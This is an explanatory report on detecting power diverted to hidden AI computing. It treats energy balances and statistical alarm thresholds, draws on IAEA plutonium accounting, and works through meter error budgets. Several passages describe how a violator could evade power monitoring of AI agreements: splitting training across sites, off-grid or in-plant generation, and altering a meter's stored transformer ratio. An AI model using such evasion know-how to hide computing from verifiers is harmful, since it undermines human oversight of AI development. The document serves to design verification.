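# Energy accounting and the statistical detection of power diverted to hidden computing

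## Energy balances and the three ways power can be diverted

Energy accounting means comparing the energy supplied to a place with the energy used there over the same period, and trying to explain any difference. Electricity companies do it to find theft and faulty meters, and gas companies do it to find leaks. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium and plutonium to check that none has been taken. The amounts supplied and used never match exactly, because no meter is perfect and some energy always turns to heat on the way. The people doing the accounting therefore have to decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

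The method has recently attracted interest as a way to find hidden computing. Several groups have proposed international limits on AI development, but a limit does little unless the parties can check it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight such proposals, five of which list power consumption monitoring among their checks. Monitoring power makes sense because AI chips need a lot of electricity. Whether it works depends on how much power someone could divert before the missing amount stood out from ordinary error.

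### Power, energy and chips

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and engineers measure large amounts of it in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total used over time. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), which equals 1,000 of the kilowatt-hours (kWh) on a household electricity bill. Running continuously for 30 days, it uses 720 MWh.

Auditors mostly work from energy totals, but the number of chips that can run at once depends on power. A gap of 720 MWh in a month could come from a 1 MW load that never switches off or a 24 MW load that ran for 30 hours. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months of continuous running, so the sustained load is usually the greater concern.

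AI computing capacity is commonly measured in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the manufacturer's datasheet to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. That is 1.3 kW per chip, so 1 MW runs roughly 770 of them. The chip itself draws 700 W, according to Scher and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The rest powers the processors, memory, network cards and fans in the same server. Cooling the building takes additional power.

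The 1.3 kW figure is a convention, and others round differently. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity equal to that many H100s) need about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. Improvements in chips matter more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate 1 MW would power the equivalent of nearly 2,000 H100s after two years. So 770 H100-equivalents per megawatt is a low estimate for anyone who can get newer chips.

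### The energy balance

Electricity travels long distances from power stations over high-voltage transmission lines to substations, where transformers lower the voltage, and distribution lines then carry it to consumers. *The Changing Structure of the Electric Power Industry 2000* describes the distribution system as running from the substations to the consumers' meters. Those substations and meters are also the natural places to measure the energy entering and leaving the system.

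Technical losses are the energy that wires and transformers give off as heat when current passes through them. The US Energy Information Administration estimates in *How much electricity is lost in electricity transmission and distribution* (2023) that these losses averaged about 5% of the electricity transmitted and distributed in the United States from 2018 through 2022. Non-technical losses are energy that reaches users who are never billed for it, because of theft, a broken meter, a missing customer record or an unmetered supply, as with some street lighting.

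An energy balance puts the measured and estimated amounts together, for one defined area and one stated period:

*U* = *S* − *M* − *L*

Here *S* is the metered supply into the area, *M* is the metered use inside it, *L* is the estimate of technical losses, and *U* is the remainder, called unaccounted-for energy.

Suppose a town gets all its power through one substation. In a 30-day month the substation meter records 36,000 MWh, an average of 50 MW. The customers' meters add up to 34,100 MWh, and the utility's engineers estimate that 4.5% of the supply, or 1,620 MWh, was lost as heat. That leaves 280 MWh unaccounted for, an average of 0.39 MW over the month's 720 hours, which is enough for about 300 H100s. A few greenhouses with bypassed meters might use the same amount, and the same gap would appear if the engineers had slightly underestimated the losses.

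Supply and use come from meters, but losses are calculated, so an auditor who has no separate estimate of losses cannot isolate *U*. The US national figures have this problem. According to the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025), US power plants generated 4,304 billion kWh in 2024. Adding 33 billion of imports, then subtracting 19 billion of exports, 3,962 billion of sales and 136 billion that companies generated and used themselves, leaves about 220 billion kWh. EIA calculates its figure for "T&D Losses and Unaccounted for" by this same subtraction, so the account balances every year even if some of the power was diverted.

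Individual American utilities similarly use one line of their annual EIA form to report electricity lost in transmission and distribution "and/or unaccounted for", according to Catalyst Cooperative's documentation of the form's fields.

The 220 billion kWh amounts to an average of 25,000 MW, enough to run 19 million H100s, but most of it is surely heat lost in wires. Separating that heat from the rest requires an assumed loss rate, and the result is very sensitive to the rate chosen. In its *Annual Energy Review 2011*, EIA took losses to be a flat 7% of gross generation and called what was left "unaccounted for". Applying 7% to the 2024 generation figure gives losses of about 301 billion kWh, some 80 billion more than the entire remainder, so unaccounted-for energy would be negative. Theft can't be negative, but a negative result is an ordinary sign in energy accounts that some estimate is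 off. Moving the assumed rate by a tenth of a percentage point shifts the result by 490 MW, enough to run 380,000 H100s.

### Three ways to divert power

Diversion means using power for purposes that nobody has disclosed to the auditor. It can take three basic forms, and the energy balance directly tests for only one of them.

The crudest way is to take power before the meter, by tapping a distribution line or bypassing one's own meter. The substation meter still registers the extra supply but no customer's meter does, so the whole amount is added to *U*. If someone in the invented town drew a steady 2 MW this way, the monthly gap would rise from 280 MWh to about 1,720 MWh. Comparing the substation's readings with the sum of the customers' readings shows this gap, and extra meters on individual lines or transformers can narrow down where the power went.

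A more careful diverter would pay for every kilowatt-hour and lie about what it was for. Supply and metered use would then rise together, and *U* would not change. The auditor must instead check whether the customer's consumption fits its declared business. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre, because smelters draw comparable amounts of power. Commercial records would also help, since a smelter that bought its usual electricity but no ore, and shipped no metal, would be suspicious.

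A load's shape is only a weak clue to hidden computing. Data centres draw power at a high and nearly constant rate, day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less after hours. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the same flat profile fits cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with heavy refrigeration and factories that run continuously. They cite the EIA's count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. A 500 MW supply would run about 385,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each. A 100 kW load would not stand out among those of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

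The owner of a declared data centre can also run more chips than they report. Scher and Thiergart describe a check for this called "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with what the building actually draws. They warn that the comparison is difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

The third way is to generate the power outside the metered system. A company that runs its own turbine and uses the output on site puts nothing onto the grid, so none of the terms in the grid's balance changes. Small generators may not appear in the statistics at all, because EIA's main electricity data leave out plants below 1 MW, though EIA tabulates small solar installations separately. A generator just under that limit could power about 770 H100s, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues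 would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

Governments can divert power on a larger scale. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, and judge that a state could, with some difficulty, covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility of putting the data centre inside a power plant, where it could take electricity before the plant's outgoing meter. The plant would then just look inefficient to an outsider.

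Fuel records can reveal a load that runs on off-grid generation and that no electricity meter registers. These include gas deliveries, diesel purchases and the ratio of fuel burned to electricity sent out. They are less useful for a naval reactor, which runs for many years without refuelling.

A grid energy balance is best at detecting a tapped line, and a well-resourced state has the least reason to divert power this way. Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring among their ten verification methods, but acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful and would rather track the chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they think this is probably too little to reveal a secret data centre.

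### Errors and alarms

How small a diversion an auditor can hope to find depends on the random and systematic errors in the energy balance. If a bathroom scale's reading varies by about half a kilo each time someone steps on it, that is random error, and averaging twenty weighings removes most of it. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, such as that of a scale that always reads one kilo heavy.

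The same thing happens in the invented town. Suppose each hourly reading of the substation meter has a random error of about 1%, or 0.5 MWh. These errors largely cancel, so the total over 720 hours is typically wrong by only about 13 MWh. If the meter also always reads 0.2% high, this much smaller error adds 72 MWh to the measured supply every month. If true losses are 5% of supply but the engineers assumed 4.5%, that adds another 180 MWh to the unexplained gap. Together, the two systematic errors account for 252 of the 280 MWh that looked suspicious, without any theft.

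Errors alone can produce a gap, so an auditor needs a threshold for deciding when a gap signals a diversion. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real diversions. The false alarm probability is the chance that the test signals a diversion when there is none. The detection probability is the chance that it signals one when a diversion of a given size is happening, and a missed detection is a failure to signal in that case.

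Raising the threshold for an investigation reduces false alarms but lets more theft go undetected. Suppose that when nobody is diverting power, the town's monthly balance is typically 200 MWh from zero (formally, its standard deviation, sigma, is 200 MWh), and that the errors are normally distributed. An auditor who investigates every gap above 100 MWh will raise a false alarm about 31% of the time. Raising the threshold to 600 MWh cuts false alarms to about 0.1%. But the auditor will then catch a thief who takes 300 MWh a month, enough for some 320 H100s, only when errors add at least another 300 MWh to the gap, which has a probability of about 7% in any given month.

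A common compromise is a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. The smallest diversion detectable at those rates is 3.29 times sigma, which here would be 658 MWh a month, or a little over 0.9 MW. That is enough to run about 700 H100s in a town that uses 50 MW. Even a 5% false alarm rate is uncomfortable in practice, because an auditor responsible for 1,000 such towns would have around 50 false alarms to investigate every month.

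## Choosing the size of diversion to detect and the alarm threshold

The auditor in the invented town can reliably detect a diversion of 0.9 MW. Whether that is good enough depends on how much diverted power would matter, which metering cannot determine. Nuclear inspectors faced the same question in the 1970s when deciding how much missing plutonium to look for. They chose an amount, and have struggled for decades to meet that detection goal.

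### The detection goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements that commit it to the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agreements gave no figures. In 1977, an advisory group of outside experts supplied figures for how much material counts as significant, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The group advised a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5% (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*).

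A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment, which needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. These figures allow for material lost in making the bomb.

The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a loss of nuclear material on how long a state would need to turn that material into weapon components. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel. Its goal is to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, though it can allow longer in countries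 where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

Critics say these numbers are too lax. Cochran finds it puzzling that the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days that the agency allows for shaping the metal. He and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, also argued that the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. They estimated that a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. Experts therefore disagree by a factor of eight about the amount worth detecting, even though physics fixes the amount a weapon requires.

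### Countable items and bulk material

Inspectors divide a nuclear plant into areas and draw up a balance for each one. The balance covers the time between two physical inventories, when the operator measures everything on hand. For plutonium, that usually means once a year. Material unaccounted for is then

MUF = *PB* + *X* − *Y* − *PE*

where *PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out, and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. The sum *PB* + *X* − *Y* is what the books say should be there, and *PE* is what the operator actually finds.

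A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,450 kg should have 550 kg left according to its records. If the operator finds 490 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 60 kg, or more than seven significant quantities.

The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero wherever material comes as countable items, such as sealed cans in a vault. It investigates any other figure, though the cause may turn out to be a clerical mistake. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual, describes the usual checks, in which inspectors identify the cans, see that the seals are intact, and measure a random sample. Some of these measurements have to be precise, because a thief might take a little from many cans instead of emptying a few.

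In a plant that handles liquids and powders, nobody expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero. Every weighing and chemical analysis has an error. Plutonium also sticks to the insides of pipes and gloveboxes, where the operator may have to estimate the amount from a model. The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each type of plant, as a standard deviation relative to the material handled: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and 25% for nuclear waste stores.

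This error can hide a theft. The agency's list of concealment methods includes "diversion into MUF", which means taking material from a bulk plant and letting the loss pass as measurement error. It also includes falsifying records to understate what a plant received or overstate what it shipped. An electricity thief who taps a line relies on the first method, because the missing energy looks like a bad estimate of losses. A customer who misdescribes its business is doing something closer to the second.

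Electricity is a bulk material, while computer chips can be counted individually, which is a good reason to prefer tracking chips, as Scher and Thiergart do. Complete records would reveal even one missing chip, but the existing records are far from complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for. A million H100s would draw 1,300 MW, so auditors have reason to monitor power as well.

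### Where 3.29 sigma comes from

A bulk balance never closes exactly, so inspectors treat it as a statistical test. In Pillay's account, either nothing is missing and the balance is zero on average, or something is wrong and the average is not zero.

Assume, as in the town, that the errors are normally distributed, and that a diversion does not change their standard deviation, σ. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. When nobody is diverting anything, the average is zero, so a threshold of

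*T* = 1.645σ

produces false alarms 5% of the time.

Now let someone divert an amount *D*. The balance varies as much as before, but around *D* instead of zero. The test misses the diversion whenever errors pull the balance below *T*, and that happens only 5% of the time if *D* is 1.645σ above *T*. The smallest diversion that the test catches 95% of the time is therefore

*D* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

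The alarm threshold for the town is therefore 329 MWh a month, half the minimum detectable diversion of 658 MWh. A thief who took exactly 329 MWh a month would have an even chance of going unnoticed each month, because errors are as likely to push the balance below the threshold as above it.

This version of the test responds only to apparent losses. Pillay's manual illustrates one that also responds to apparent gains, using limits on both sides of zero that contain 95% of balances when nothing is missing. Those limits are 1.96σ from zero, which raises the minimum detectable diversion to about 3.6σ. An auditor looking only for theft can detect smaller diversions with the one-sided threshold, but should still investigate a large apparent gain. If the town's meters recorded much more use than supply, some error would have to be larger than the auditor had assumed, and an error in that direction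 could hide a real theft.

An auditor can greatly reduce false alarms with a modest loss of sensitivity. Raising the threshold to 3.09σ cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50. It also raises the minimum detectable diversion by 44%, to 4.74σ, which in the town is an increase from 0.9 MW to about 1.3 MW.

The 0.1% figure is optimistic, though. Stuck meters and lost blocks of customer records cause huge errors more often than a normal distribution implies. Reducing σ is a surer way to improve the test, since halving it halves the detectable diversion at any choice of rates.

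### The Rokkasho calculation

In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula to a plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. It would dissolve 800 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year and extract the plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retells the argument. The agency had its own name for the minimum detectable loss, the "expected accountancy capability", and calculated it as

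*E* = 3.29 × δ × *A*

where δ is the relative error of the balance and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between inventories.

Used fuel is a little under 1% plutonium, so Rokkasho would handle about 7,500 kg a year. The agency expected an error of 1% at this type of plant, which makes σ about 75 kg. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

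The result is even worse for a single significant quantity of 8 kg, which is about 0.1% of the plant's yearly plutonium. The alarm threshold would be 123 kg. A diversion of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6.2% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from the test.

Lyman says a diversion must exceed 246 kg before one could conclude with 95% certainty that it had happened. This confuses the alarm threshold with the size of diversion to detect, which the town example separates. A measured shortfall above 123 kg would trigger an investigation at the 5% false alarm rate, and 246 kg is the diversion that inspectors would catch 95% of the time. The correction helps the agency only a little, because 123 kg is still enough for 15 bombs by the agency's own measure.

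To detect 8 kg in a yearly balance, the plant would have to cut its error from 1% to about 0.03%. Alternatively, it could take inventories more often, so that less plutonium passes through between them. Miller showed that weekly inventories could make it possible to detect a single significant quantity. However, Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment. For weekly inventories, operators would therefore have to measure the plutonium while it was still in the pipes and tanks, and those measurements also have errors.

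It is less clear how well the 1% figure describes the real plant. The IAEA derived it from operating experience in the 1970s and still gives the same value in its 2022 glossary. The agency expects it of a normally run plant of this type, and Rokkasho might do better. But even a plant three times as accurate could lose 82 kg, or ten significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing.

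### Performance criteria or planning guides

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the agency acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the recommended probability. For a time it used a looser standard based on *E*, the "accountancy verification goal". They object that this lowered the standard to a level existing safeguards could meet. The agency's revised inspection criteria of 1991 did not mention the goal. Lyman notes that some people saw its removal as an attempt to tighten standards, but he thinks it could equally have been meant to conceal how badly the accounting performed.

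On paper, the IAEA still has the stricter goal that an inspection at a plant be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during the balance period. Inspectors now rely more on seals and cameras to make up for the limits of the accounts. These help with storage tanks and pools of used fuel, but Kuperman and colleagues say that cameras cannot cover many of the pipes, valves and pumps in between.

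Most of this history comes from the agency's critics. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, are more sympathetic. They trace the difficulty to the 1970s, when American engineers built a plant at Barnwell to process 5 tonnes of fuel a day, a throughput that made the goals harder to meet. They call Rokkasho the largest challenge the agency had faced, but they expected success there, based on 30 years of experience with better instruments and with involving inspectors while engineers are still designing a plant.

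Analysts disagree about what the detection goals are for. The 1977 advisory group called its numbers provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not requirements, and Cochran records that the agency accepted them as such. Miller thought it reasonable to use them as performance criteria, partly to keep the system credible and partly because strict international accounting would push countries to guard their plutonium against thieves at home. If he is right, a plant that cannot meet the goal does not have effective safeguards. Lyman goes further and argues that countries should not run such plants without highly credible assurance that inspectors would detect every significant diversion in time.

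The planning view is easier to defend than its critics allow, since a goal that no large plant can meet may still help an agency decide where to send its inspectors. But it also lets the agency avoid accountability, because nobody can say that it has failed. The accountancy verification goal was at least an open statement of how much could go missing undetected. Countries negotiating limits on power could avoid a similar dispute by writing down the diversion they want to detect, publishing the diversion their accounts can actually detect (3.29σ), and agreeing beforehand what to do if the accounts fall short.

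Accepting more false alarms would not have been enough to meet the detection goal at Rokkasho. Even with a false alarm at one inventory in four, the minimum detectable diversion would be 2.32σ, or about 173 kg, which is more than 20 significant quantities. Lyman argued that after the September 2001 attacks people would tolerate more false alarms, as they do at airports. In a later paper, Kuperman, Lyman and colleagues warned that operators who hear too many false alarms may start ignoring them or switch the system off.

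### From a stock of plutonium to a flow of power

An electricity grid stores almost no energy outside batteries and reservoirs, so both inventory terms drop out of the MUF equation. This leaves the energy balance, *U* = *S* − *M* − *L*.

Electricity cannot be measured again after it is used, so an auditor has only the readings taken at the time. A nuclear inspector with doubts, by contrast, can press the operator to clean out the equipment and weigh what comes out, as eventually happened at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan.

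The diversion to look for is a sustained flow, since chips can run only while power reaches them. By analogy with the significant quantity, the *significant power* of a prohibited computation is the steady power it would need, which likewise depends on what the prohibition covers. AI training is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵, and those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set it at 10²⁷.

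Suppose the violator trains on H100s for 100 days. Take each chip's peak speed as 10¹⁵ operations per second and assume that it achieves 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations then needs about 2,900 chips, which draw 3.8 MW at 1.3 kW each. The other limits scale in proportion:

| Training limit (operations) | H100s running for 100 days | Significant power | Energy for the whole run |
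|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.38 MW | 900 MWh |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3.8 MW | 9,000 MWh |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | 900,000 MWh |

These figures leave out cooling. They range from 0.38 MW, which is what about 350 American homes use, to 380 MW, the output of a sizeable power station. The proposals therefore differ by a factor of a thousand, while experts on plutonium disagreed by a factor of eight.

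For a fixed number of operations, the power needed is inversely proportional to the length of the run. Performing 10²⁵ operations in 30 days would take about 12.5 MW, while a violator who spread them over a year would need only about 1 MW. With the same type of chip, either run uses about 9,000 MWh, so the slower one is harder to detect in a monthly energy balance but adds the same amount to the annual total.

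The length of the run also sets the auditor's deadline, much as the time needed to make a bomb sets the deadline for detecting diverted plutonium. Monthly balances would give three chances to catch a 100-day run before it finished, while annual statistics would usually reveal it only afterwards, if at all.

More efficient chips reduce the power needed in direct proportion. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10²⁵ run would need about 1.5 MW with chips two years newer than the H100 and 0.36 MW with chips five years newer, slightly less than a 10²⁴ run needs on H100s. These figures also depend on the assumed fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, and a violator whose chips achieved only 20% would need twice the power.

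Better algorithms would also let a developer reach the same dangerous capability with fewer operations, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. No comparable trends affect the significant quantity of plutonium. An agreement that fixed its significant power in megawatts would become less strict every year.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that methods for training over slower connections let a violator use smaller, scattered sites. A 3.8 MW run split equally among ten towns would add only 0.38 MW to the gap in each.

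Some of the proposals also limit computing speed, which can be a much tighter constraint. Miotti and colleagues would cap it at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre at 10²⁰. If those limits refer to peak speed, they correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or 13 MW and 130 MW, regardless of how long a run lasts. At 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take nearly eight years. An auditor enforcing Miotti's proposal should therefore look for 13 MW rather than the 380 MW in the table.

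The rules for licensing and monitoring apply to much smaller training runs than the prohibitions do. Scher and colleagues would monitor any run above 10²² operations. A run of that size spread over 100 days needs three H100s and about 4 kW, roughly what an electric oven draws, which is too little for any grid balance to detect.

In the town, with its 50 MW supply and σ of 200 MWh a month, a 10²⁵ run on H100s would add about 2,700 MWh to the monthly gap, more than 13σ, which the auditor could hardly miss. A 10²⁴ run would add only about 270 MWh, less than the 329 MWh threshold, and would set off the alarm in roughly 39% of months. Adding up several months would raise that chance to the extent that the errors are random.

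To detect the smaller run 95% of the time from a single month's balance, the auditor would need to cut σ from 0.56% of the town's supply to 0.23%. That is about the accuracy the IAEA expects of a uranium enrichment plant, and a utility that has to estimate its line losses will find that hard to match.

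## Estimating the error from meters and line losses

The town's auditor assumed that σ was 200 MWh a month. A real auditor has to work it out from the errors in the supply meter, the customers' meters and the engineers' estimate of technical losses. The meter errors are easier to estimate because meters have published accuracy limits, but the error in the loss estimate usually contributes more to σ.

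### What an accuracy class promises

Utilities sort revenue meters, the ones that determine bills, into accuracy classes. The class number is the percentage error allowed in laboratory tests over most of the meter's load range, with a looser limit at very low loads. The *American National Standard for Electricity Meters* (1997), a standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) known as C12.20, lists the tests that meters of classes 0.2 and 0.5 have to pass. A class 0.2 meter built for up to 200 amperes may be off by up to 0.2% at loads from 3 to 200 amperes, and by up to 0.4% at 2 amperes. For class 0.5, the limits are 0.5% and 1%.

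Those limits hold at about 23°C, with a steady voltage and a smooth supply. The standard permits a further deviation of 0.1% if the voltage is 10% too high or too low, another 0.1% if the frequency is off by 2%, and up to 0.4% as a 200-ampere meter warms up under full load. A class 0.2 meter can therefore be wrong by more than 0.2% in service and still meet the standard.

The load test also compares each meter with its own reading at a moderate load (30 amperes for a 200-ampere meter). A meter that reads 0.3% high at every load would pass this test, so the utility has to remove that kind of error by calibration.

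Tighter classes now exist. The 2015 edition of C12.20 covers a class 0.1 (Kelechava, 2017, *ANSI C12.20-2015*). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020) added a class 0.1S to IEC 62053-22, its standard for high-accuracy meters. The "S" marks meters that stay accurate at light loads.

### Current and voltage transformers

A high-voltage line carries far more current and voltage than a meter can handle. A current transformer therefore produces a small copy of the current, such as 5 amperes when the line carries 2,000, and a voltage transformer does the same for the voltage. The meter multiplies the two copies. If the current transformer's copy is 0.2% too small, the recorded energy will also be 0.2% too small, even if the meter is perfect.

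Current transformers have accuracy classes too, and their errors grow at light loads. The international standard, IEC's *Instrument transformers* (2012), applies to newly manufactured units, so it does not guarantee how a transformer performs after decades in a substation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Current Transformers* (1992), which drew on an earlier IEC standard, gives these limits:

| Current, as % of the transformer's rating | Class 0.2 | Class 0.2S |
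|---|---|---|
| 1% | no limit | ±0.75% |
| 5% | ±0.75% | ±0.35% |
| 20% | ±0.35% | ±0.2% |
| 100% | ±0.2% | ±0.2% |

The limits apply only if the meter and wiring connected to the transformer draw between 25% and 100% of the power it was designed to supply. Electronic meters draw much less than the old spinning-disc type, so replacing the meter but keeping the transformer can bring the load below 25%.

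A current transformer also shifts the timing of the current slightly. This matters because power depends on how closely current and voltage rise and fall together, a quantity engineers measure by the power factor. The power factor is cos φ, where φ is the angle between current and voltage, and it equals 1 when they are exactly in step. If the transformer shifts the current by a small angle δ, the relative error in the measured power is about

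δ × tan φ

Class 0.2 allows a phase shift of 10 minutes of arc (0.0029 radians) at full load, which produces an error of about 0.1% at a power factor of 0.95 and 0.5% at a power factor of 0.5. The *Application Note* (2017) from Continental Control Systems, which sells power meters, warns that the limits on this shift are not always tight enough for the whole system to meet the American meter standard, especially below 10% of rated current. It gives the example of the American class 0.3, which allows 15 minutes. By the formula, that shift produces an error of about 0.75% at a power factor of 0.5.

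Some contracts therefore limit the error of the whole chain. *Private Network Technical System Requirements* (2017) does this for British generators that hold government-backed contracts. On circuits above 100 MVA (roughly 100 MW), it requires a class 0.2S meter, a class 0.2S current transformer and a class 0.2 voltage transformer. The overall error must stay within 0.5% when the current is between 10% and 120% of its rated value, within 0.7% between 5% and 10%, and within 1.5% between 1% and 5%. When the current is well out of step with the voltage, the limit is 1%.

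Meters are allowed a larger percentage error at light load, but that error amounts to fewer megawatts. On a 1,000 MW circuit, an error of 0.5% at full load is 5 MW. At 4% of full load, the error may reach 1.5%, but 1.5% of 40 MW is only 0.6 MW. An auditor looking for megawatts should therefore worry most about the heavily loaded circuits.

### Adding up many meters

Most balances involve many meters, and whether their errors cancel depends on their causes. Suppose a total flow *T* divides equally among *N* meters. Each meter has an independent error with relative standard deviation *r*, and all the meters share an error with relative standard deviation *s*.

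Each meter's own error contributes *rT*/*N* to the total. Independent errors add as squares, so *N* of them give a variance of *N* × (*rT*/*N*)², which is *r*²*T*²/*N*. The shared error pushes every meter in the same direction, so it contributes the full *sT* to the total however many meters there are. Together they give

σ = *T* × √(*r*²/*N* + *s*²)

Suppose the town has 15,000 customers whose meters each have an independent error of about 1%, plus a shared error of 0.2%. In the total, the independent errors shrink to 1%/√15,000, or less than 0.01%, but the shared error remains 0.2%. Replacing every customer's meter with one ten times more accurate would therefore make almost no difference unless it also reduced the shared error.

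Meters can share an error because the utility calibrated them all on the same test bench or bought them in one batch with the same flaw. Cold weather can also cause a shared error, since it affects all the outdoor meters at once.

The *r* in the formula covers errors that differ between meters, including errors that stay constant over time. If one meter always reads 0.7% high, averaging its readings over time won't remove the error, but among 15,000 meters, others will read low.

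The formula also assumes equal flows. If one large customer uses half the town's power and 1,000 small ones share the rest, the errors cancel only as well as they would for four equal meters, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the large customer's meter. When flows are unequal, 1/*N* is replaced by the sum of the squares of the customers' shares.

Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction for nuclear material in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*. They say that inspectors need separate estimates of random and systematic errors to find the uncertainty of a sum, and that the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty does not try to separate them. An auditor who knew only that each meter had a combined error of 1% could not tell whether σ for the town's customers was closer to 3 MWh a month or 340.

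### A 1 GW campus

Now take a data-centre campus that draws a steady 1 GW (1,000 MW) through a single metering point, with a class 0.2 meter, current transformer and voltage transformer. The class gives only the limits of the error, so a reasonable assumption is that any value between −0.2% and +0.2% is equally likely. A uniform distribution of this kind has a standard deviation equal to its limit divided by √3, or about 0.115%. Three independent errors of that size combine to

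√(3 × 0.115²) = 0.2%

So σ is 2 MW, and the minimum detectable diversion is 3.29 × 2, or 6.6 MW. That would run about 5,100 H100s.

This estimate assumes that use is measured without error. If the campus measures its use as accurately as its supply, the variance doubles, σ rises to 2.8 MW and the minimum detectable diversion becomes 9.3 MW, or about 7,200 H100s. A training run of 10²⁵ operations spread over 100 days needs 3.8 MW, and a test on this balance would detect it about 38% of the time. The test would almost always detect a diversion of 13 MW, which corresponds to the computing-speed cap proposed by Miotti and colleagues. The balance would still miss chips that the operator meters but does not declare.

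Several incoming lines would reduce the supply-side error if their errors were independent. With four equal lines, σ on the supply side would fall by half, and the minimum detectable diversion would fall from 6.6 to 3.3 MW. If half of the original 0.2% were common to all four lines, perhaps because the transformers came from the same factory and test laboratory, the formula gives σ = 1.3 MW and a minimum detectable diversion of 4.4 MW.

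Treating the errors as uniform is a judgement that would be too pessimistic for instruments a laboratory has recently checked and too optimistic for old ones. The British rules accept a current transformer with a test result up to 1.5 times its class limit, once the uncertainty of the test itself is included, and allow a meter to run for ten years between calibrations. The error limits also cover only unintentional errors. The meter converts its readings using a stored transformer ratio, and anyone who could change that ratio by 1% could hide 10 MW on this campus, so the rules require passwords and seals.

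### Distorted currents

An error budget that adds up known errors leaves out any that nobody has thought of. Bonner and colleagues call the missing error "dark uncertainty" and say inspectors encounter it whenever comparisons of real measurements show more scatter than calculated. For example, gamma-ray measurements of uranium enrichment can have a random error below 0.5% in good conditions, but measurements on drums of uranium oxide suggest a larger error there.

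Household electricity meters had a similar problem. C12.20 tests accuracy on a supply that is nearly a smooth sine wave, but many modern devices draw current in short, sharp spikes. A dimmer, for instance, switches the current on partway through each cycle. In 2015, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands found that some electronic meters misread such currents by up to several hundred percent.

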